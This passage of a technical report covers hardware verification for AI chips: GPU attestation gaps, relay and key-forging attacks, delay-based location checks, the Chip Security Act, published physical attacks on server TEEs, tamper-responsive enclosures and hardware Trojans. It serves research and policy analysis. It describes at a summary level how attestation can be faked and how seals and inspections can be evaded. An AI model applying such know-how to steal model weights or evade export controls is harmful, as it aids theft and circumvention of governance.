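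| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain, according to NVIDIA |

In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's release announcement, but anyone who can tap the wires between them can read the traffic. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, acknowledges this and adds that equipment for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to obtain. That difficulty offers some protection against a dishonest technician but very little against a state. Blackwell's NVLink has encryption hardware that works at close to full speed, according to another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user in that thread confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a later driver.

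NVIDIA calls its Rubin-generation system the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. A verifier would need 108 reports for such a rack, counting one per GPU and CPU, plus those of the switches. Even if all the reports are valid, they don't prove that the chips that signed them are in the rack or will stay there. If the verifier challenges GPU 40, the operator can pass the challenge to a spare GPU in another building and return that chip's valid answer (a relay attack). The operator can also attest the right GPU and then replace it (a substitution attack).

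The verifier therefore needs evidence about the connections too. Each device could set up an encrypted link with its neighbor and include that link's key in its signed report. An unattested device wouldn't have the key and couldn't take part. Software in the confidential part of each CPU could also check the GPUs attached to that CPU and refuse all others. An outsider who has verified this software could then rely on its checks. The outsider would also need a list of the devices that belong in the rack and a rule for handling replacements when a device breaks.

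In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed open problems including how to bind separate components against relay and substitution, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and inconsistent implementations. NVIDIA's own BlueField-3 network card is an example of inconsistent implementation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* acknowledges that the card follows a draft standard and puts its firmware hashes in a certificate field officially reserved for a different kind of record. A verifier written strictly to the official registry could misread the hashes.

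Network cards can produce evidence of their own. BlueField-3's certificates contain one hash for the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another for the firmware that runs afterwards. However, NVIDIA's description of the protected rack mentions only GPUs, CPUs and the interconnects. This omission may not matter much to someone protecting a model, because if the software encrypts data before it reaches the card, a malicious card can lose or delay the data but not read it.

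Reports from every declared chip would show that those chips exist, but not that there are no others. This matters to a regulator who wants to know how many chips took part in a training run. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want governments or auditors to be able to verify a cluster's configuration. They suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could also limit how many accelerators can work together. An undeclared chip would be much less useful if declared chips exchanged data only with listed partners and the operator couldn't add to the list.

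### Where a device's key comes from

Remote attestation depends on the device's private key staying secret. With key injection, a machine on the production line generates each key pair and sends the public key to the certificate authority. Whoever controls that machine can keep copies of the private keys. The manufacturer can generate the keys inside a sealed security module and require two people to operate it, but a remote verifier cannot check that the manufacturer did so.

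If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip. To copy that key, somebody would have to extract it from the finished chip or know something about the random numbers used to generate it. Suppose a saboteur alters the random number generator to produce only about 4.3 billion (2 to the power of 32) different secrets. The output would look random, and chips in an ordinary batch would be unlikely to share a key. But the saboteur could use a few servers to try all the possible secrets until one produced the chip's public key.

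Generating keys on the chip also doesn't stop anyone from certifying a device that doesn't exist. The certificate authority receives a public key from the factory but never sees the chip it came from. A factory employee could create a key pair on a laptop, add the public key to the day's batch and receive a genuine certificate for a nonexistent chip. An auditor would notice if the factory reported 10,000 good chips and the authority had issued 10,003 certificates. A more careful employee would submit the laptop's key in place of a real chip's key and scrap that chip as defective, so that the totals agree.

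NVIDIA says that the factory fuses the signing key into the GPU and that no code on the GPU or its host can read it. That protects the key from the datacenter's operator but doesn't show how the key was created. A buyer worried about the factory would want to know where the key was generated, who could read it before it was fused into the chip, and what the certificate authority requires as proof that a chip exists.

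### Three cases in which every check passes

A genuine GPU can run approved firmware that has a serious bug, and its report will still be valid and accurate. If an attacker later uses the bug to take control, the measurements don't change, because they record the code that the chip loaded at start-up. NVIDIA's hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset, but an attacker may still be able to corrupt the data the firmware works on and make the original code do something harmful.

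NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. Repeating it every hour would catch a machine that had restarted with different firmware, but it might miss this attack, because firmware under the attacker's control could still request signatures over the old, good measurements. The remedy is to fix the firmware and have verifiers reject the vulnerable version, but there is no reason to reject that version until someone discovers the bug.

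Moving the same chip, with sound firmware, to another building doesn't affect its report, because its key, certificate and measurements don't depend on where it is. If the customer has encrypted its data for that particular chip, the operator's software still can't read it. But the customer may have chosen the original building for its guards and cameras, and somebody in the new one may have the time and equipment for the "sophisticated physical attacks" that Nertney and Mandakolathur place outside the protection's scope. An official enforcing export controls only needs to know where the chip is, and the report doesn't show that.

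The manufacturer's own certificate authority can do the most damage. If it certifies a key held on an ordinary server as a GPU's key, the server can pose as a protected chip, just as it could with a copied key. Evidence from the Intel or AMD processor doesn't prevent this, because even a processor that works correctly will encrypt the customer's data for the false GPU, which decrypts and keeps it. Confidentiality requires both makers to be honest, so the second maker's attestation adds another party the customer must trust and doesn't provide a backup.

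A government could find this attractive because altering a design or a production run takes months and affects every buyer, while a false certificate takes almost no effort to issue and can target a single customer. A public log could cover certificates as well as firmware, and verifiers could refuse any certificate missing from it. But a false entry would look like the rest until somebody tried to match it to a physical chip. The owner is best placed to do this, since it can record the identities of its chips on delivery and give verifiers the list. This blocks false devices that appear later, but it requires verifiers to trust the owner.

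### Estimating location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a challenge puts a limit on its distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2, or 1,500 km. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The smaller figure is safe only if the verifier knows that the signal went through ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the vacuum speed, so the verifier should use 1,500 km if the operator might build a special link.

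Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a scheme of this kind, as explained by Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 km away, takes at least 17 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a chip next door on a congested network. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the technique with H100s.

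Part of the delay is the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, only 6 remain for travel and the limit shrinks to 900 km. The verifier should subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure the chip can't sign faster. If the chip can sign in 1 millisecond, 9 remain for travel and the true limit is 1,350 km.

An operator can always make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, so a slow reply calls for a follow-up but doesn't prove smuggling. Relaying the challenge to a distant chip only adds delay. To make the chip seem closer, a cheat could bribe whoever runs the landmark, or copy the chip's private key onto a computer near the landmark, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in another country. The check therefore depends on the key staying secret, as every other kind of attestation does, and also on whoever runs the landmark. It also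 doesn't show who uses the chip. If a company in China rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the GPU stays in its approved location and passes the check.

Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA has developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delay, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. The customer has to install it. According to NVIDIA, its Fleet Intelligence service, which gives customers an inventory of their GPUs by site, also uses an installed agent, and the general release includes attestation. A smuggler can choose not to install such software, so it helps against diversion only if somebody investigates chips that never report.

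### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reported in *Business Standard*. The bill aims to keep the chips from reaching countries of concern such as China. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

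The bill, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025, doesn't require attestation. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, lists three acceptable mechanisms: inspections of the premises, sworn statements by companies, and signals that the chip sends when it connects. A sworn statement relies on the honesty of the company that signs it, which may be a front for the smuggler. An inspection relies on the inspector and covers only the day it takes place. A signal relies on the device key and on whoever receives the signal. The article describes the signal as the hardest of the three to evade, and reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found it the cheapest.

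The industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put it in writing. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account. At the end of November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that some form of tracking is practical. The announcement doesn't show whether this tracking would work against an operator determined to deceive it.

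By early November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final package and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last consent needed. Congress still had to pass the package before the act could become law.

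If the bill becomes law, officials could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but couldn't switch it off. Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting.

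## Physical tampering by whoever holds the machine

Remote attestation depends on a private key never leaving the chip, and the datacenter's owner is better placed than anyone to extract it. A remote attacker can reach only the software that a machine exposes to the network, and has to work quickly because an administrator may notice the intrusion and fix the vulnerability. The owner employs the administrator, so it can keep trying for months. It can install any operating system, take a server out of the rack, open it and connect instruments. If it ruins the server, it can buy another of the same model and use what it has learned.

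O'Gara and colleagues point out that most work on chip security has aimed to protect a device's user from somebody else, whereas rules about what an AI chip may compute make the user a possible attacker. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats a domestic regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, because any employee who knew might report it. Such a company might alter a handful of machines and claim to have lost them. A state could secretly assign hundreds of specialists, or thousands if it no longer minded being caught. O'Gara and colleagues also say the tools are getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that can image a circuit and the ion beams that can alter one.

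### What the processor makers exclude

The companies that make server processors don't claim to stop an attacker who holds the machine. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for a new attack because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", its technology for confidential virtual machines. Intel calls two similar attacks "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" that its memory encryption offers, and doesn't plan to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's engineers also treat sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs as out of scope.

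Intel (2026) is more specific in a technical paper on memory protection. Intel expects its processors to stop hostile software from reading protected data, changing it undetected or restoring old memory contents. Against physical attack, it promises confidentiality only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once and cannot watch it change. It promises no protection against physically restoring old contents. The normal mode also gives no protection against undetected physical changes, and an optional mode gives only partial protection.

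These limits are reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears bugs in its software or intruders on its network. As Bellemare observes, the customer relies on the cloud company to keep physical attackers away, which makes the company a trusted party. Intel advises that "relying parties should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". A regulator or rival state that wants to check the owner can't follow this advice from a distance, because the owner provides the physical protection.

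### Attacks on server TEEs

Between late 2024 and October 2025, university researchers disclosed four inexpensive physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) in servers. They affected SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, and SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Technology affected | What the researchers obtained |
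|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, late 2024 | $10 | AMD's server TEE | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, October 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

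The Hacker News (2025) compared the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap. WireTap's equipment can be bought second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and SecurityWeek also reported the $10 figure for BadRAM. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind Battering RAM, says an attacker could get the necessary access through a datacenter's maintenance staff and leave no trace. Chipmakers had issued firmware defenses after BadRAM, but Battering RAM defeated those too, according to the abstract of TU Graz's May 2026 talk, *Past the Perimeter*.

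TEE.fail matters most for AI datacenters because it works on recent servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM concerned the third generation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. The machine's owner has both from the day of delivery, while an outsider would find it hard to get both.

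An earlier estimate put the equipment for this type of attack at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost to less than $1,000, within reach of hobbyists. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest official trust status, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject the machines.

SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The weakness was in the Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues used an Intel key to forge proof of a protected environment that did not exist, and passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. Both checks passed, although their programs were running without protection. A customer's protection against the machine's owner can therefore fail even if the GPU's own key remains secret.

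Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position on physical attacks. The company does recommend the optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode uses memory space otherwise available for correcting errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Servers already in use will probably stay exposed until their owners replace them.

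### The damage from one stolen key

An extracted attestation key, like one copied at the factory, lets an ordinary computer pose as a protected one. If a verifier accepts reports from 10,000 certified servers and one owner has extracted the key from one of them, any valid report could come from an impostor, because the verifier doesn't know which key was stolen. Even honest owners' reports are then weaker evidence. A verifier that keeps records might notice hundreds of machines using the same certificate, but a thief who wants to steal one AI model needs to send only one false report.

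The manufacturer can end this by revoking the stolen key's certificate, but someone first has to discover the theft, and the owner has no reason to report it. Revocation also can't recover secrets that customers have already released. The owner can then use the same equipment and experience to extract a key from another server.

Tampering with one machine does more damage if many machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system for confidential contracts, gives all its validating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed confidential data across the whole network.

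Verifiers can limit the damage by accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. They would then reject a key stolen from any other machine. Several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel says platform owners can use their machines' certificates to show which machines they control. But somebody has to compile the list and guard the buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, cites a talk in November 2024 that had already called cloud attestation insufficient and the physical security of TEEs brittle. A list works well for a customer who trusts an established cloud company, but it doesn't help a state that suspects the company and its government of cooperating.

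### Seals and cameras

A verifier that distrusts the owner needs some physical protection that the owner doesn't control. The simplest kind is tamper-evident, which lets an inspector tell afterwards that somebody has opened the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years. Manufacturers could also mount components so that removing and replacing them leaves marks.

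Seals have a mixed record, and people can apparently defeat some Cold War types. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large fraction of a datacenter's accelerators without detection. Cameras depend on a building, power and network that the owner controls, so the inspector has to know that the picture is live and that nobody has moved the camera. A camera could sign its footage, but its signing key would be in a device on the owner's premises, like the keys the camera is supposed to protect.

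Ordinary repairs are a bigger practical problem, because a technician who opens a server to replace a part looks much like an attacker. The owner could have an inspector present at each repair, or replace the whole sealed unit and let the inspector open the old one later. Petrie and Aarne want any sealing scheme to include maintenance rules and to be tested by people hired to defeat it.

### Enclosures that respond to an attack

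A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an attack and respond before the attacker reaches the contents. In a common design, a fine conductor runs through the walls, and cutting or moving it changes an electrical measurement. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures changes in how they travel, though tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect abnormal temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged, and O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of supplying power even during shipment.

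How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on its purpose. Erasing the keys and data is enough to protect a customer's model, but the owner still has an accelerator that might run other work. An enclosure meant to enforce a limit on computing must also disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that manufacturers could add to existing accelerators to destroy critical circuits with excess voltage. Another option is to build in large numbers of one-time switches that permanently disable the chip when triggered, but this requires changing the chip's design. They also mention a more experimental option, a thin layer of heat-producing material on the chip.

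If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the datacenter would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Erasing a key interrupts the work and means setting up the machine again, while destroying a chip means buying a new one. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state could hide a signal or timer in a system that destroys chips, to sabotage another country's accelerators, so the enclosure's maker must also be trusted.

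### Enclosures that hold the key in their walls

An enclosure can also work as a physically unclonable function (PUF). The memory-cell PUFs used in some chips give a chip its own secret but don't protect anything around it. In a PUF-based enclosure, the secret comes from small manufacturing variations in the walls, for example in the electrical properties of a conductive mesh. Each time the machine starts, it measures the mesh and feeds the result to a key derivation function (KDF):

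key = KDF(corrected measurements of the enclosure)

Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the next start-up produces a different key and the machine can't decrypt its data or sign under its previous identity. No battery is needed, because the key doesn't exist while the power is off.

Heat and voltage disturb the measurements, as Bellemare notes, so the circuit has to correct them. Too little correction could lock the owner out on a hot day, but too much might let the key survive a very small hole. AI accelerators probably make the right amount harder to set, because their temperature varies so much with the load.

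An attacker who gets into the machine while it is running may be able to read the key from its circuits. Recomputing the key can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, which is too slow to catch some attacks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that the same sensing circuit switch to continuous monitoring after start-up and delete the key if it detects an intrusion.

A PUF also can't disable a chip by itself. The designers could encrypt firmware the accelerator needs, so that it can't start if the enclosure is damaged. But if every accelerator of that model uses the same firmware, one leaked copy could unlock them all. Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

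### Certification at FIPS 140-3 level 4

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's current standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. It has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and level 4, the highest, requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating under the FIPS 140 program, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

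The certificate is good evidence that a sealed, responsive enclosure is practical, but weaker evidence that one would work for AI. The certified devices are cryptographic coprocessors, which handle keys and produce far less heat than an accelerator such as the NVIDIA B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the standard to cover high-performance chips and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as power consumption. IBM and Private Machines also publish little about how their protection works, so a foreign buyer can't review it as it could an open root of trust. American and Canadian agencies run the certification program, and a Chinese verifier might not trust their findings.

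### Chip, board, tray or rack

The designer also has to decide how much to put inside the enclosure. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs in trays of four, and each tray holds two CPUs and several network cards as well.

| Enclosure | Cooling | Repair | Cabling | What must be encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Heat passes through a very thin wall, or the cooling plate goes inside | One chip lost per fault | No change | Everything leaving the chip |
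| Board with one accelerator | Air or liquid crosses the wall | One accelerator lost per fault | Every connection to the board crosses the wall | Traffic to the main processor and other accelerators |
| Tray | Liquid pipes or a heat exchanger in the wall | Up to four GPUs idle per fault | Links to switches and the network cross the wall | Traffic between trays and to the network |
| Rack | As for a tray, with many times the heat | Spares inside, or frequent opening | Links between GPUs stay inside | Traffic leaving the rack |

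The wall around an air-cooled machine needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering them with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. A closed box is easier to cool with liquid, which can circulate inside and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall. In an NVL72 rack, the 72 GPUs alone would give off about 86 kilowatts at 1,200 watts each.

Smaller enclosures need to be opened for repairs less often. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure with one accelerator would have a 5 percent chance of at least one failure, one with four about 19 percent, and one with 72 about 98 percent. In practice, Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,000 H100s, and it attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. An enclosure for a whole rack would therefore need spare GPUs that can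 take over without anyone opening it. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Larger enclosures leave less data to encrypt, because only traffic that crosses the boundary needs encryption. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its high-bandwidth memory, 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. An enclosure around the processor die alone would leave the H100's unencrypted memory outside. If the enclosure also held the memory, memory traffic would not need encryption. If it held the whole rack, NVLink traffic would not need it either, and only the connection to the wider network would have to be encrypted.

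The 2025 attacks add a reason to enclose at least the tray, because they targeted the main processor's memory, which sealing only the GPU board would leave exposed. But an attacker who opens one rack can reach 72 GPUs, and a larger enclosure has more places to look for a flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining enclosures of different sizes, since an outer one would make it harder to bring tools near a protected chip. Large enclosures are also likely to be available sooner, because they need less adaptation to each accelerator.

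### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI needs only to be tamper-evident. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. The argument is convincing when cheating requires many altered machines and inspectors can arrive in time to respond.

Take a datacenter with 10,000 sealed accelerators. If the owner has altered a fraction f of them and an inspector examines n at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

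1 − (1 − f)^n

An owner who wants to hide a large training run might alter 1,000 accelerators. An inspector who examines 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator. Even if the owner can reopen and reseal half of the altered ones without detectable traces, the chance is still 92 percent. If the training run takes three months and inspections are monthly, the inspector will probably discover the cheating before the run finishes. The inspector must also insist on seeing every accelerator on the sample list, because the owner could otherwise report the altered ones as lost.

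The same inspection does little to protect a model's weights. A host may need to open only one machine to steal them, and inspecting 50 machines out of 10,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of including that one. Inspecting every machine would make discovery more likely, but the host would already have the weights by then, and the theft could not be undone. A developer whose model runs on a host's premises has to either trust the host or use an enclosure that erases the keys before the host can reach them.

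If verifiers accept any certified machine, one extracted attestation key is enough to produce false reports, just as one successful extraction is enough to steal a model's weights. Verifiers can reduce this risk by listing the machines they accept and counting the work that each one reports. One key could then account for only one machine's work, so the owner would have to extract many keys to disguise a large training run.

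Tamper evidence also doesn't deter an owner who doesn't mind being discovered. A state that has decided to leave an agreement can break the seals openly. Only an enclosure that disables the chips would stop it from using them, and Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available now. Nobody has published a good estimate of what this would cost per device. If the state needs 100,000 working accelerators, a method that takes a week of expert work on each would be useless. But it could spend a year learning to open a single enclosure if it only wants one set of model weights.

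## Hardware Trojans: how manufacture could defeat the root of trust

Unlike an attacker who owns the finished machine, a foundry or supplier that alters a chip during manufacture doesn't have to get past seals and enclosures. The alteration is already inside when the machine is sealed, so every later protection can work as intended and still protect an altered circuit.

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit that adds or weakens a function. *A2* (Yang, Hicks et al., 2016) divides a Trojan into a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular value arriving from the network, and activates the payload, which might leak a key, give an ordinary program full control, or stop the chip from working. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active.

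Testing alone is unlikely to find a good trigger. If a Trojan responds to one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values per second will need about 585 years on average to hit it. But a trigger normally needs extra circuitry, which might show up in an image of the chip or in its power consumption. A Trojan without a trigger can be much smaller, but any tester may come across its effect. Yang and colleagues describe the attacker's challenge as building a Trojan that is both stealthy and small.

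A design bug is unintentional, unlike a Trojan, but it can do as much damage, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it. Investigators may find it hard to tell the two apart, which helps a saboteur deny responsibility. A counterfeit is a different chip sold under a genuine name, usually just to make money. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) reports that US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech in 2010 with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for equipment such as high-speed train brakes and missile control systems.

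The hardest case to classify is an undocumented vendor feature, such as a test mode that the chip company left out of the manual. The company put it in the design on purpose, so a chip that contains it matches the design. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, excludes this case because it treats the design's owner as trusted. But a Chinese datacenter that suspects NVIDIA of hiding a remote off switch has to consider it, because the feature would be as harmful to that buyer as a Trojan, and comparing the chip with NVIDIA's design would not reveal it.

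### Where a Trojan can enter

The point of entry determines how much the attacker understands about the circuit and whether a checker has anything reliable to compare it with.

| Point of entry | What the attacker works with | What a checker could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit block | The block's own code | The block's behavior with its specification |
| Design software | The circuit during conversion | The circuit before and after conversion |
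| Outside layout or test-circuit service | Logic code or a list of gates | The returned layout with the circuit sent out |
| Masks | The finished layout | The masks or the chip with the layout |
| Fabrication | The layout, materials and process settings | The chip with the layout |
| Packaging | Finished dies and their wiring | The dies and package with approved samples |

Licensed blocks are hard to check because, as Levine points out, the buyer has no trusted copy to compare them with, so checkers must look for components or signals that have no evident purpose. For the conversion steps, equivalence checking can prove mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit do the same thing. It can't be used on a finished chip, because the chip doesn't come with a formal description. *Integrity at Every Link*, by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, calls for research to extend the proof to the physical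 device. This would require automatic, error-free and non-destructive reverse engineering, which nobody has yet developed.

A dishonest foundry receives the complete layout, but the layout consists of shapes, without the names and comments that tell a designer what each part does. To make a Trojan that leaks a particular key, the foundry first has to find the circuit that handles the key. Reimann and colleagues therefore separate Trojans that require reverse engineering from those that an attacker can insert without understanding the design. The attacker has less control over when the second kind acts and what it does.

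### Changes that inspection can miss

Chip manufacturers control how regions of the silicon conduct electricity by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a logic gate's output at 0 or 1, whatever its input. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so the altered chip looks like the original in an ordinary image.

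Becker and colleagues, who first presented this idea in 2013, applied it to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing one of the original generator's 128-bit numbers. In the altered version, the saboteur knows all but n bits of the internal state, because the rest are held constant, so the saboteur's chance rises to 1 in 2^n. With n = 32, the numbers still passed the US standards agency's statistical tests for randomness, because the generator encrypts its internal state to produce each output, and good encryption turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

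The altered generator could also pass the self-test that runs each time the chip powers up. That test compares a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. It catches accidental defects, but a saboteur could deliberately match a checksum that short. Intel had left out the usual test connections because they could undermine the generator's security, so the self-test was the main check on whether it worked. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, an online reply to the study, Metzger (2013) called on chip companies to give users access to the generator's raw output, so that users could process the raw bits themselves and avoid the altered stage. A root of trust can't easily offer such access, because anyone who could read the raw bits behind its device secret could compute the secret.

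In a second example, an altered encryption circuit gave the correct result every time but drew extra power in a pattern that revealed the key to anyone who knew what to look for. Becker and colleagues evaluated their Trojans with layouts and simulations and did not manufacture an altered chip. Yang and colleagues cite later work that exposed dopant changes by removing more of the chip's layers, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal wiring. Dopant changes can only modify circuits that already exist, so they are hard to give a sophisticated trigger.

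Yang and colleagues designed and manufactured a hardware Trojan called A2 that a program can trigger. They started with the OR1200, an open-source processor, and added a tiny analog circuit in an empty part of the finished layout. The circuit stores a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge leaks away when the wire stops switching. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely for the charge to build up, but an attacker can write a program that switches it often enough to push the charge past a threshold. The circuit then changes the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the processor.

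On a 65 nm chip, the Trojan took up less than 0.08 percent of the area. It worked on all 10 chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five benchmark programs triggered it. A digital version needed 91 standard cells (the ready-made gates designers use to build chips), while the analog trigger can be as small as one gate. Its power consumption was far below the normal power fluctuations of a working processor.

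Yang and colleagues laid out the processor themselves, so they knew where to find the right wire, which a foundry might not. They believe that a foundry could find it by simulating a circuit recovered from the layout, and that a public specification would help. The OR1200 is also far simpler than an accelerator, and five programs are a small sample of what a customer might run. The need for a special program is less of an obstacle in a datacenter that rents out its machines, because the attacker can become a customer and run it.

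In response, *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed detection circuitry for this type of Trojan, since many earlier methods had assumed that Trojans consist of digital logic. However, the suspected foundry also makes any detector on the same chip, and Becker and colleagues had already warned that a saboteur could alter such circuitry too.

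Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues studied which standard cells a saboteur could swap without a visible difference (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, March 2026). They used public electron-microscope images of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. An earlier study of the same images had missed some swapped cells at 28 nm, and it was unclear whether this was because the images were too poor or the cells too similar. Dorschel and colleagues averaged many images of each cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright spots. Their score runs from 0 for no matching vias to 1 for identical patterns.

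| Process node | Average similarity of cell pairs | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.5 | 5 |

Most of the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it, so better images of the same kind would not solve the problem at 28 nm. To see what a saboteur could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, another small open-source processor. Exchanging two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot.

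The researchers did not manufacture either version. The alteration has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. More expensive imaging that shows dopants might distinguish some of the identical-looking cells. Still, the study lowers the estimate of how many people an attack requires. One employee or intruder with access to the layout files could swap the cells, and an honest production line would then manufacture the altered chip.

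The study also suggests that designers avoid the nine cell types involved in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. A saboteur could still insert one of them, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. In the test design, the overhead was 0.013 percent in area, 0.047 percent in timing and 0.022 percent in power. This defense doesn't protect against dopant changes or added circuits. Leading AI chips use much smaller process nodes than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike at those nodes, but they base this on a single library at the smallest node they studied.

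### Why attestation can't establish honest fabrication

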